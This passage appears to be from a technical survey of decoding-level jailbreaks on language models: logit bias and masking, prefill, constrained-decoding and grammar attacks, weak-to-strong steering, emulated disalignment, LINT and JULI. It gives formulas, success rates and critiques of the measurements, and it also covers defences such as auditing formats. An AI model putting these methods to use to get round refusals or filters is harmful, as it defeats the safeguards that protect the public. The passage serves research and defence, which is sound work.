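The strict version of the method rules this out mathematically. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the server accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. Suppose the draft model gives C a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 1.8%. The draft model proposes C half the time and the server accepts 3.6% of those proposals, so C appears in 1.8% of answers, as it would without the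 draft. At temperature zero, the server accepts only the large model's most probable token, which is R.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this in practice with Llama and Qwen models on the serving software vLLM. With strict checking, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs matched ordinary decoding exactly. The other 267 differed because of rounding in the arithmetic, and only 10 of them changed a safety verdict. A draft model that Kadadekar trained to prefer harmful answers gave the same final text as a normal draft model in all 4,006 comparisons. Switching to a different number format changed 36% to 53% of outputs, but every safety rate stayed within the study's margin of 3 percentage points.

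Rounding can thus change an individual answer while barely affecting the average. Rounding and inconsistent verdicts from the judge probably both contributed to the variation that Larsen saw at temperature zero. A caller who repeats a request may get a slightly different answer even with greedy decoding.

Kadadekar's main tests on each pair of models could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 to 8 points, and a test with a 70-billion-parameter model had no ordinary decoding run for comparison. Kadadekar also makes no claim about temperatures above zero, where some servers use a looser acceptance rule to gain speed. That rule removes the guarantee that the draft model cannot affect the result.

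## Forcing or forbidding particular tokens

A caller who can control individual tokens can force C rather than wait for the model to produce it. The caller can edit the logits, prefill the answer with C, or require an output format that R would violate. These methods need different kinds of access, but all override the model's most likely token without changing its parameters.

### From a bias to a mask

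Adding 5 to C's logit raises it from 0 to 5. The refusal gap falls from 4 to −1, and C's probability at temperature 1 rises from 1.8% to 73%. If a token has probability p, adding a bias b to its logit gives it the probability

p′ = p × eᵇ / (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

The bias multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, which is about 148 when b is 5. A bias equal to the refusal gap gives C a 50% chance, and a bias of 8.6 raises that to 99%. The largest median gap Li and Liu measured was 14.8, so OpenAI's documented range of −100 to 100 is far wider than an attacker would need on similar models.

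Subtracting 5 from R's logit has the same effect as adding 5 to C's, but only because the example has two tokens. A real vocabulary contains many tokens that can begin a refusal. Lowering the logit of one spreads its lost probability over all the other tokens, including those that begin refusals, whereas raising C's logit makes every other token less likely. But an API's logit bias normally applies at every position, so a large bonus for C can make the model repeat C. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can change the logits at one position only.

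As the amount subtracted from R grows without limit, R's probability falls to zero. This limiting case is a mask, which permits some tokens and forbids the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, each token i in A gets the probability

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over the tokens in A, and every other token gets zero. When A contains C but not R, C's probability is 0.018/0.018, or 1. It would also be 1 if C had started at one in a million, and changing the temperature would make no difference. When A contains several tokens, the mask keeps their probabilities in the same proportions, so the model still chooses among them. A prefill amounts to a mask that permits exactly one token at each position until the prefill ends.

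All of this affects only the first token. If 90% of answers that open with C are harmful, as in the earlier example, a bias of 5 produces a harmful answer in 66% of draws, and a mask or a prefill does so in 90%. Published success rates for these attacks therefore mostly measure what a model does after the forced tokens.

### Forced openings and suppressed refusals

In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) forced the model to pick particular tokens by adding a large enough constant to their logits. One part of the attack forced the first few tokens of the answer to express agreement. The other part applied throughout the answer. Whenever the model was about to write a word from a short list of negative words, the attack forced a word with the opposite meaning instead.

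They tried each part separately and both together on the 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of answers that a model judge classed as harmful. The last column shows the results for the full attack with the agreeing opening cut to a single word.

| Model | Opening only | Suppression only | Both | Both, one-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 68% | 91% | 85% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 84% | 50% | 87% | 56% |
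| Marcoroni-7B | 84% | 71% | 89% | 83% |
| Llama-2-7B-LoRA-assemble | 64% | 30% | 69% | 33% |

The opening contributed more than suppression did. Adding the opening to suppression gained between 18 and 38 points, while adding suppression to the opening gained between 3 and 10. The opening's length mattered a great deal on two of the models. On the Llama model, a one-word opening added only about 3 points to suppression alone, so the model could evidently still refuse after one agreeing word.

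Zhao and colleagues cite the 33% in the last row as the success rate for forcing a single agreeing word on Llama 2, and use it to argue that a forced opening is a weak attack. But the original experiment also used suppression, and it tested a community fine-tune of Llama 2, not Meta's chat model. A slightly longer opening without suppression reached 64% on the same model. The 33% figure supports a narrower claim, that a single forced word is often not enough.

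Suppression also made phrase matching unreliable. With suppression alone, 92% of the Llama model's answers contained no negative words, but the model judge classed only 30% of all the answers as harmful.

Substituting opposites can also make an answer wrong. In one printed example, the software reversed a statement about what the law forbids, and the model continued from the false version. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also asked models for the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 people. Depending on the model, between 88% and 100% of the answers contained something in the right format, but the check only matched patterns and could not distinguish real details from invented ones. They confirmed that some of the details were real.

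All four models are from 2023 and long outdated. The comparison between the two parts of the attack is still useful, because most later tests of prefill omit suppression and so measure only the opening.

### Prefill through an API

With a prefill, the caller sends the forced opening as ordinary text, without using logits. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, published in January 2026, isolated the effect of where that text is placed. The researchers had a model rewrite each harmful request as the start of reasoning that complies with it. They placed the same text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's answer, and compared the results across 32 open-weight models and five test sets.

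At the end of the prompt, the text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 to 5.0 points. At the start of the answer, a strengthened version raised it by 34.6 points when the models reasoned first and by 41.4 points when they did not. The only difference in the input was whether the text came before or after the special tokens that open the model's turn. The paper's explanation is that safety training teaches models to judge the text before those tokens, but they treat the text after them as their own writing and continue it. The paper also gives a short mathematical proof, but the proof assumes that nearly all of the model's attention falls on the last few tokens, which is most of what it is meant to show.

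The same study then tried the attack on hosted models. These are the success rates on AdvBench.

| Hosted model | Plain request | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
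| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two DeepSeek rows come from one model behind two interfaces, chat and fill-in-the-middle completion. In fill-in-the-middle completion, a programmer supplies the text before and after a gap, and the model fills the gap. The model gave harmful answers to 41% of plain requests through this interface, compared with under 2% through chat. An interface can therefore weaken refusals even when the caller adds no prefill.

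The Gemini 3 Flash result is consistent with the 78% to 83% that Brůna and colleagues measured on the same model using a single agreeing sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance also matches their result for Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok's rate was low partly because a separate safety mechanism returned errors.

The OpenAI rows are weaker evidence about the models themselves, because OpenAI's own API does not support prefill. A service may accept a final message in the model's role but treat it as a finished turn and start a new one. The agreeing text would then be part of the conversation, but the model would not have to continue it. DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests.

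### Why success rates for prefill differ so much

Other tests found much lower rates. In *Sockpuppeting*, Kien Do (2026) tested prefill for the security company Trend Micro. The article says it tested 11 models but gives results for ten. Three rejected the prefill outright. On the other seven, the attack succeeded on between 0.5% of probes (GPT-4o-mini) and 15.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Struppek and colleagues, by contrast, got close to 100% on most of the recent open-weight models they highlighted.

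Much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted successes. Do sent each model 420 probes and counted each one separately. Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts at each request, using 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each, and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. In Do's test, Qwen3-32B complied with 3.3% of probes. If every attempt at every request had an independent 3.3% chance of working, 115 attempts would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but the two results are much closer than they look.

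Do's data can be counted per probe or per prompt. The 420 probes are consistent with 14 kinds of attack on each of 30 prompts. If every attack used the same 30 prompts, the 66 successes against Gemini 2.5 Flash involved at least 5 prompts and possibly all 30. The success rate would then be between 17% and 100% per prompt, compared with 15.7% per probe.

The wording of the opening also affects how often the attack works. Across six recent open-weight models, Struppek and colleagues found that a general expression of agreement worked on an average of 19.6% of requests, while agreement that named the specific request worked on 47.1%. The best kind of opening averaged 73.7%. Openings that disrupted the text, for example by reversing it, did poorly. On GPT-4o, Do found that basic openings failed entirely and that most successes came from longer attacks, which also invented earlier turns of conversation,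 so those results measure prefill combined with other tricks.

The same openings work more often on some models than on others. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tried three simple openings on three older open models and counted a request as a success if any of the openings worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Trying three openings instead of one raised the success rate by up to 38 percentage points.

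Counting can't explain the whole difference, however. According to Do, the best single opening in that study worked on about 95% of requests to the Qwen model, while Do measured only 3.3% per probe on a larger model from the same family. The two tests also used different requests. Do's probes asked models only to write malicious code or reveal their system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever set up the service. Writing working code takes more skill than answering a factual question, and judges may disagree about whether a system prompt has leaked. Do also gives no success rate without a prefill, so nobody can tell how much the prefill added to these results.

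For reasoning models, the measured success rate also depends on whether harmful reasoning counts or only the final answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested nine reasoning models with the strongest kind of opening on the SorryBench test set. On average, 16.6% of final answers were harmful, but the rate was 32.5% when harmful passages in the reasoning also counted. Struppek and colleagues also counted detailed harmful reasoning as a success, even if the final answer was a refusal. This is sensible for an open-weight model, whose user can read everything, but it overstates what a caller gets from a hosted model whose provider hides the reasoning.

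The placement of the opening can greatly change the outcome. When Struppek and colleagues placed openings in the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, it gave harmful responses to 25% of requests. The rate rose to at least 99% when they supplied an empty reasoning section and put the opening directly in the answer. The model was comparatively safe when it reasoned, but a caller who controls the start of its output can make it skip the reasoning.

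### What a forced answer is worth

Skipping the reasoning makes the model less capable. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%. With an empty reasoning section and a forced opening, its score fell by 10 to 54 points, depending on the kind of opening. An attacker who needs careful technical work could therefore get a model that complies but is much less capable. The loss would matter less for the many harmful requests that need only facts.

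Tailoring the opening to the model can also keep the loss in performance small. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening to suit this model's usual way of reasoning, with little refinement. It worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a similarly tailored opening had a success rate of 54.8%, compared with about 32% for the best general-purpose opening. A test that uses only general-purpose openings may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

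They also compared prefilled answers with answers from copies of the same models whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals. A judge model compared the answers on clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited copies' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models. For anyone who can download the Qwen models, prefill is therefore the easier attack but probably the less useful one. Editing the parameters can damage a model, so these comparisons don't show how much the prefill alone lowered answer quality.

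### How a required format restricts each token

Many APIs let a caller specify a format for the answer, so that another program can read it reliably. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says the feature guarantees valid output through constrained decoding. In an example from Anthropic, the model reads a message from a potential customer and returns a record of the person's name, email address and preferred plan, and whether they asked for a demonstration.

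The software masks every token that could not lead to a valid record. At the start, only tokens that can open a record remain. When the model reaches the last field, only "true" and "false" are valid, and the model chooses between them according to its probabilities. The name field can contain almost any text, so the model can choose from nearly as many tokens there as usual.

By contrast, the format fixes the field names in advance, so only one continuation is valid at those positions. The model writes it with probability 1, however unlikely it would otherwise have been. The caller has put words into the answer without needing access to view or edit the logits. These words are harmless labels, but whoever writes the format chooses the fixed text, and the software checks only whether the output fits the format.

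Constrained decoding can therefore do what a prefill does, even on a service that rejects prefills. Unlike a prefill, a format can also fix text later in the answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a harmful phrase inserted partway through a refusal could turn the rest harmful. A format can also forbid the token that ends the answer until the record is complete, so the model can't avoid a harmful answer by stopping early.

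If R begins a sentence and an ordinary format requires a record, the mask rules out R at the first position, but the model can still refuse inside a free-text field. Fixed text that already commits the model to helping makes such a refusal less likely, for the same reason that a prefill does.

### Attacks through the format, and what an audit catches

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this route with harmless-looking prompts and harmful fixed text in the format. On AdvBench, its direct attack succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of requests to three proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have superseded all nine.

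The JBShield filter checked the prompts throughout but made no difference, because they contained nothing harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same filter had cut the success rate of each of five prompt attacks to below 1%. The constrained-decoding attack also worked across two serving programs and two constrained-decoding engines, though one engine produced some empty or garbled outputs. The weakness is therefore in constrained decoding itself rather than a bug in one product.

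The researchers then ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, on the format as well as the prompt. The table shows the AdvBench results for the three proprietary models.

| Model | Plain request | Direct attack through the format | Same attack with the format audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% |

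The audit works because the direct attack has to include its harmful text in the format, where a classifier can read it. Checking formats the same way as prompts is therefore an obvious precaution for any provider that accepts them from callers. The audit was less effective on other test sets. On SorryBench, between 15.5% and 16.8% of attacks still succeeded, and the average success rate across the three models and five test sets was 7.9%. Llama Guard flagged 97.7% of the attack formats, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 90.2%, and GPT-4o, used as an auditor, flagged all of them.

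A variant that spread the harmful request across the prompt and the schema still succeeded on 75.8% of requests to GPT-4o when an auditor examined both together.

In the same paper's tests on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from 2024, requiring a data format roughly halved the probability of a refusal. After the direct attack forced harmful text into the answer, outright refusals disappeared, but safe continuations remained likely until the researchers added further pressure. As in the tests of short prefills, forced text changed the probabilities but did not determine the outcome.

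### When the format itself is harmless

An audit for harmful content can miss some formats that weaken refusals, because they contain nothing harmful. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) sent plain requests for malicious software and used standard, publicly available grammars to require that the answer be valid Python. A refusal written as an English sentence isn't a valid program, so the mask blocked it and the model had to respond in code.

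The tests covered five models, accessed through commercial APIs. One judge decided whether each response was harmful, and a stricter one decided whether the code did what the request asked. The table shows how often each judge answered yes on 182 requests from the RMCBench test set.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, Python required | Does what was asked, plain | Does what was asked, Python required |
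|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 55% | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28% | 53% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 66% | 14% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15% | 85% | 13% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 86% | 17% | 64% |

Across both test sets, the attack raised the average rate of harmful responses from 22.0% for plain requests to 67.4%. The stricter measure, which counts only responses that would give an attacker what they wanted, more than tripled, from 11.0% to 36.6%. Nearly half of the responses that looked harmful under attack therefore failed the stricter measure. Another model made both judgements by reading the code, so even the stricter figure does not prove that the programs would run.

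The effect was smaller for models that refused less to begin with. Five older open-weight models rose from 54.9% to 81.8% on average, while Llama 3 8B rose only from 60% to 63% on RMCBench. On the other test set, Llama 3 8B's code did what was requested 27% of the time with the grammar and 34% without it.

Zhang, Lu and Li attribute the effect to training that teaches models to refuse only in ordinary sentences. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini partly overcame this limitation by often answering with a valid statement that does nothing, which amounts to a refusal in code. These refusals were fragile. When the grammar excluded that statement too, GPT-5's rate of harmful responses on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and nobody has shown that its successors have more varied ways to decline in code.

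Forbidding refusals one at a time is much less effective. An earlier method, AttackPrefixTree, queries the model repeatedly and builds a format that excludes the refusals it receives. Zhang, Li and colleagues called it unworkable in practice because the engines it names do not support the kind of rule it needs. Zhang, Lu and Li ran it as a comparison, and it raised the average on the five API models only from 22.0% to 27.7%. A list catches only some of the many ways a model can phrase a refusal, whereas restricting output to a programming language excludes nearly all ordinary sentences at once.

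None of these constrained-decoding tests included Anthropic's models. Zhang, Li and colleagues left them out because Anthropic's API did not offer constrained decoding at the time. It does now, so the omission is a gap in the evidence and no longer suggests that the attack can't be tried on those models. According to Anthropic, the API now returns a refusal as an ordinary successful response, with a separate field that gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. This may help against the attack, because a format restricts only the tokens in the answer and should not affect a refusal reported in that field.

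## Correcting the model's probabilities at every token

A logit bias adds the same number to a token's logit at every position, and a prefill ends once the model starts generating. Some attacks instead calculate a new adjustment for each token at each position, based on the text so far. They can raise C at the start of an answer and then stop, or intervene again if the model begins to refuse halfway through.

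Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, write these attacks in a common form:

log p′(token) = log p(token) + B(token)

Here p is the probability from the model under attack and B is the correction, which can be positive or negative. The software then rescales the results to sum to one. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment get B by comparing other language models. LINT relies on a program that rates possible sentences, and JULI trains a small network to produce B.

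### Borrowing the correction from smaller models

Zhao and colleagues' weak-to-strong attack uses two versions of a small model to steer a large one. One is the safe version that the developer released, and the other is a copy that the attacker has retrained to comply with harmful requests. For each token, the correction is

B = α × [log p(unsafe small model) − log p(safe small model)]

where α sets its strength. A token that the unsafe model favours more than the safe one gets a boost, and a token that it favours less gets a penalty.

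Suppose the safe small model has a refusal gap of 3 and the unsafe one has a gap of −2. The safe model gives C a probability of 4.7% and the unsafe model gives it 88.1%. With α = 1, the correction is +2.92 for C and −2.08 for R, a difference of 5. This lowers the large model's gap:

new gap = 4 + (−2 − 3) = −1

C's probability in the large model rises from 1.8% to 73%. A caller who could add 5 to C's logit would get the same result, but here the two small models determine the adjustment, which is different at the next position.

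The attack works best when the small safe model refuses about as firmly as the large one. If the large model's gap were 12, the same correction would leave it at 7, and C would appear about once in 1,100 answers. Doubling α would reduce the gap to 2, but it would also double every other difference between the two small models, including those unrelated to refusing.

All three models must share a vocabulary, because the attack adds and subtracts their scores token by token. If the large model treats a word as one token and the small models split it into two, the small models have no single score for the large model's token. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues point to methods for matching tokens across different vocabularies, but in their experiments they always took the small models from the target's family.

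The correction fades as the answer gets longer, because the safe and unsafe small models' probabilities differ most at the start. After that, the ratio of their probabilities approaches 1, and the large model writes the rest with nearly its own probabilities. In principle, this lets a small model with little knowledge steer a large one without reducing the quality of its answers to the small model's level. It also limits the attack, because the correction does nothing to stop the large model if it starts to refuse again at a position where the small models' probabilities match.

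### What the 99% success rate measures

Zhao and colleagues reported success on at least 99% of AdvBench requests for five models, all from 2023. Three of the five answered most of those requests without any attack.

| Model | Plain request | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% |
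| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% |

Most of the evidence that the attack defeats refusals therefore comes from the two Llama models. Adding a system prompt to these models made little difference, and the attack's success rate stayed between 96.5% and 100% across two test sets.

These success rates come from phrase matching. By the same measure, trying many temperatures on Llama-2-13B-Chat and keeping the most harmful answer succeeded on 94.0% of requests. However, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of those answers at 2.43 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.84 for the weak-to-strong answers. The weak-to-strong attack's main advantage over changing the temperature was therefore that its answers were more harmful, which the success rates barely reflect.

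Zhao and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge whether the attack had succeeded in 100 answers from the attacked 13B model. The workers agreed with phrase matching on all 100. This is weak support for phrase matching, because the attack had succeeded on 99% of that test set, so labeling every answer a success would have agreed with the workers almost as often.

The attack depended heavily on the choice of small models. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrained small model with an ordinary base model, the success rate fell to 39.8% on the 13B model and 35.7% on the 70B model. A pair of small models with only 1.3 billion parameters succeeded on 74.0% of requests to the 70B model.

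### Whether the large model's knowledge comes through

An attacker who already has an unsafe small model could ask it the question directly, so the attack is useful only if the large model gives better answers. GPT-4 rated the attacked 70B model's answers to AdvBench at 4.07 on average, compared with 3.47 for the unsafe 7B model. Zhao and colleagues also found little overlap in wording between the two models' answers, but this is poor evidence that the large model's answers are better, since two people answering the same question separately would also share few phrases.

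Mathematics problems are a better test because they have known answers. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, attacked a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics. Their small pair was an ordinary 8B model and a copy trained to refuse in the same way. The table shows the share of problems solved, out of 300 at each level of difficulty, when they applied the weak-to-strong formula throughout the answer with α = 1.

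| Difficulty | Small model alone | Original large model, without refusal training | Attacked large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 70% | 73% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 52% | 56% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 22% | 26% |

The attacked model solved 12 to 19 percentage points more problems than the small model that steered it. It also did slightly better than the original large model, but that difference could be chance. The attack therefore recovered roughly all of the large model's ability, at least on this task. Researchers artificially added the habit of refusing mathematics to a finished model, so it may be easier to undo than a developer's own safety training.

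### Pushing a base model away from its safe version

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, introduced an attack that needs no retrained model. It starts from the base model, which has had no safety training, and uses the chat version only as something to move away from. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the correction is

B = λ × [log p(base model) − log p(chat model)]

and the attack adds it to the base model's own log probabilities. Here λ sets the strength, like α in weak-to-strong.

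Suppose the base model is undecided, with a gap of 0, and safety training has widened the chat model's gap to 4. With λ = 1, the new gap is 0 + (0 − 4) = −4. C now has a probability of 98.2%, which is exactly what R has in the chat model. If safety training had widened the gap to 8, the new gap would be −8 and C would reach 99.97%. Stronger refusals in the chat model therefore produce a stronger push towards compliance, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Safety Alignment for Large Language Models May Backfire!*

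The attack needs a base model with the same vocabulary as the chat model, and developers do not always release one. When they do, an attacker can also use the base model directly, since it has no safety training. But base models often stray from the question, and the correction makes the base model more likely to answer and less likely to stray.

Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions and stay on topic as well as to refuse. The difference between the two models includes all of these changes, so reversing it can damage the answer.

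### Picking lower-ranked continuations with a scorer

*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LINT, which intervenes at only a few positions. In the common form, B is zero at almost every position. At the chosen positions, B is large enough to make one selected token certain, however low the model ranked it.

LINT first lets the model answer normally, then finds the sentence where the answer turns away from the request. In a plain refusal, this is the first sentence. LINT discards everything from that sentence on and takes up to 1,000 of the most likely tokens that could replace its first one. The model writes a full sentence from each token, and a scorer rates how well each sentence answers the request, from 0 to 1. LINT keeps the highest-scoring sentence, and the model continues from there. If the answer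 turns away again, LINT repeats the process.

In the R and C example, the scorer would compare the sentence that begins with R to the one that begins with C. As long as C was among the candidates, the scorer would choose it, even if C had a probability of one in a million.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues first considered two simpler scorers. One rejected sentences that contained negative words, but models can decline without using any. They may also change the subject, as in an example where a question about laundering money gets instructions for washing clothes. The other was a classifier for harmful text, but a sentence from the middle of a harmful answer may look harmless alone. The researchers chose an existing model for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. It compares each candidate sentence with the request, so it can identify a relevant sentence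 even if that sentence would look harmless by itself.

On 50 harmful requests to five open models from 2023, LINT produced a complete and relevant harmful answer 92% of the time on the first attempt and 98% of the time with five attempts. GCG and another prompt-search method reached 62%. Two or more of the researchers checked each LINT answer against 50 reference answers, which makes these figures more credible than ones based on phrase matching. A separate 100% rate from automatic classifiers provides little evidence, because LINT keeps working on an answer until the target model itself classifies the text as harmful.

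LINT needed only 2.4 to 3.0 interventions per answer on average, depending on the model. Once a model had begun to comply, it usually continued for several sentences before it stopped complying. This matches the account of shallow safety training, but some of these old models also refused again partway through an answer, and weak-to-strong has no mechanism for finding those positions.

### Learning the correction with a small network

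JULI uses a small network that takes the target model's log probabilities for the next token and returns a correction for each token. The software adds the corrections to the log probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the answer and repeats. The network has fewer than 1% as many parameters as the target, and Wang and colleagues trained it in advance on a small set of harmful questions and answers. JULI doesn't need a second language model or a scorer during the attack.

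The network holds little harmful knowledge of its own. When Wang and colleagues generated text from its output alone, they got near-gibberish. The network mostly learns which of the target's candidate tokens to make more likely. In the first 100 answers to AdvBench, it barely changed the probabilities at most positions. The large changes came mainly at the beginnings of sentences, where a model can start to refuse.

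Wang and colleagues argue that the knowledge they extract is already present among the tokens the model ranks as most likely. They fed 100 harmful answers from a dataset to several models one token at a time. At each position they checked whether the next token was among the model's five most likely, and it was more than 85% of the time. This shows that a caller who sees only a few tokens at each position can still assemble such an answer. It is weaker evidence that the models contained the knowledge, because much of any fluent text is easy to predict from the words before it. A comparison with harmless or false answers would help to distinguish knowledge from this general predictability.

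A network trained on one model also had some effect on another from the same family. On AdvBench, a network trained on Llama 3 3B raised the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B's answers from 1.40 out of 5 for plain requests to 1.98, while a network trained on the 8B model raised it to 4.09. Most of the effect was therefore lost in the transfer on this test set, although Wang and colleagues call the transferability good.

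### JULI on Gemini

A caller can't add a correction inside the software that runs a hosted model. JULI instead uses log probabilities and prefill to control decoding. At each position, it corrects the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (five for Gemini) before choosing one. The attacker must also know the model's vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues report that Gemini shares its tokenizer with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

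The table shows average results on AdvBench for two scores. For the Harmful Score, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The Info Score runs from 0 to 5 and also reflects whether an answer is detailed and usable. FLIP is an attack that disguises the request in the prompt, and the agreeing opening is a short, general prefill.

| Model | Attack | Harmful Score | Info Score |
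|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain request | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreeing opening | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FLIP | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | JULI | 4.19 | 3.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain request | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agreeing opening | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FLIP | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | JULI | 2.52 | 1.74 |

The headline result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 4.19 out of 5. The paper also reports a 3.19, which it calls a "harmful score" at one point but lists as the Info Score in its results table. An Info Score of 3 means that the answer does what the user asked but is too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm.

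On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FLIP did better on the Harmful Score and JULI did better on the Info Score. To compare the scores with human judgement, two of the researchers rated 120 answers from open models. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.81 for the Harmful Score and 0.82 for the Info Score. The Harmful Score averaged 2.88, much higher than the averages of 1.48 for the human ratings and 1.88 for the Info Score. Part of that difference arises because a refusal gets 1 on the Harmful Score and 0 on the Info Score.

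Wang and colleagues suggest that JULI did better on the Pro model because a more capable model has more knowledge to extract. Two hosted models are too few to establish this, and the paper's results on open-weight models do not support it. JULI scored 4.66 on Llama 3 3B and 4.57 on the larger Llama 3 8B. Google has released newer Gemini models since these tests.

### The attacks side by side

Wang and colleagues also ran all four attacks on open-weight models. The table gives the average Harmful Scores on AdvBench, with GCG for comparison. The Circuit Breakers column is for Llama 3 8B with that training defence added.

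| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.04 | 3.04 |
| GCG | 1.38 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 2.77 |
| Weak-to-strong | 2.38 | 1.37 | 1.64 | 3.82 |
| Emulated disalignment | 4.10 | 4.28 | 2.96 | 1.26 |
| LINT | 3.77 | 1.95 | 3.70 | 4.21 |
| JULI | 4.57 | 3.08 | 4.22 | 4.76 |

JULI had the highest score on every model except the one defended with Circuit Breakers, though its inventors ran the comparison and may have known how to get the best results from their own method. Emulated disalignment did best on the defended model, where it scored slightly higher than on the undefended one. This is because the attack generates text from the base model, which never had the defence, and uses the defended model only to find the direction to avoid.

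Emulated disalignment failed on Qwen2.5 1.5B, scoring well below a plain request. The tests do not establish why, but this chat model refused fairly little to begin with, so the difference between it and its base model may reflect general instruction-following more than refusals. If so, reversing that difference would mostly make the answers worse.

JULI also overcame training that had worked well against forced openings. Qi and colleagues had trained a Llama 2 7B model to refuse even after a harmful opening. On this model, a simple prefill that agreed to the request scored 1.01, and JULI scored 4.72. Unlike a prefill, JULI corrects the probabilities at every token, so it can also override a refusal that comes after the opening.

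### Why the results for weak-to-strong disagree

Weak-to-strong did far worse in these tests than in the original experiments, where it succeeded on more than 99% of requests to Llama 2 models. Part of the gap comes from the scoring methods, because phrase matching gives full credit for any answer without a refusal, while an average score also reflects how much help the answer provides. But Zhao and colleagues also reported GPT-4 ratings, which averaged 3.84 and 4.07. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same rating instructions for the Harmful Score, which averaged 2.38 on Llama 3 8B and 1.64 on Llama 2 7B. They used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4, which could shift the averages somewhat but is unlikely to account for a drop of 1.5 points or more.

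Newer safety training in Llama 3 doesn't sufficiently explain this either. Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama 3 70B with a pair of 8B models and succeeded on more than 95% of requests in MaliciousInstruct, although they again judged success by phrase matching. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack scored lower on the older Llama 2 7B than on Llama 3 8B.

The small models are the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues used a pair of one-billion-parameter models against Llama 3 8B, while Zhao and colleagues got their best results from pairs with seven or eight billion parameters. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, shrinking the pair to 1.3 billion cut success on Llama-2-70B-Chat from 99.2% to 74.0%, and skipping the retraining cut it much further. The correction is too small if the safe model refuses only weakly or the unsafe model still refuses. Wang and colleagues do not report how often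 their unsafe small model complied alone, so readers cannot check this directly. They also name the pair only for Llama 3 8B. It is unclear which pair they used on Llama 2 7B, because no smaller Llama 2 chat model exists.

The strength of the correction may also have differed. Zhao and colleagues used an α above 1 for their main results, whereas Wang and colleagues used the default settings in each rival attack's published code. Rerunning the attack on one target with both pairs, and scoring each with both judges, would settle most of the disagreement. Until then, the best reading is that the attack can reach 99% with a well-matched, thoroughly retrained small model but scores low without one.

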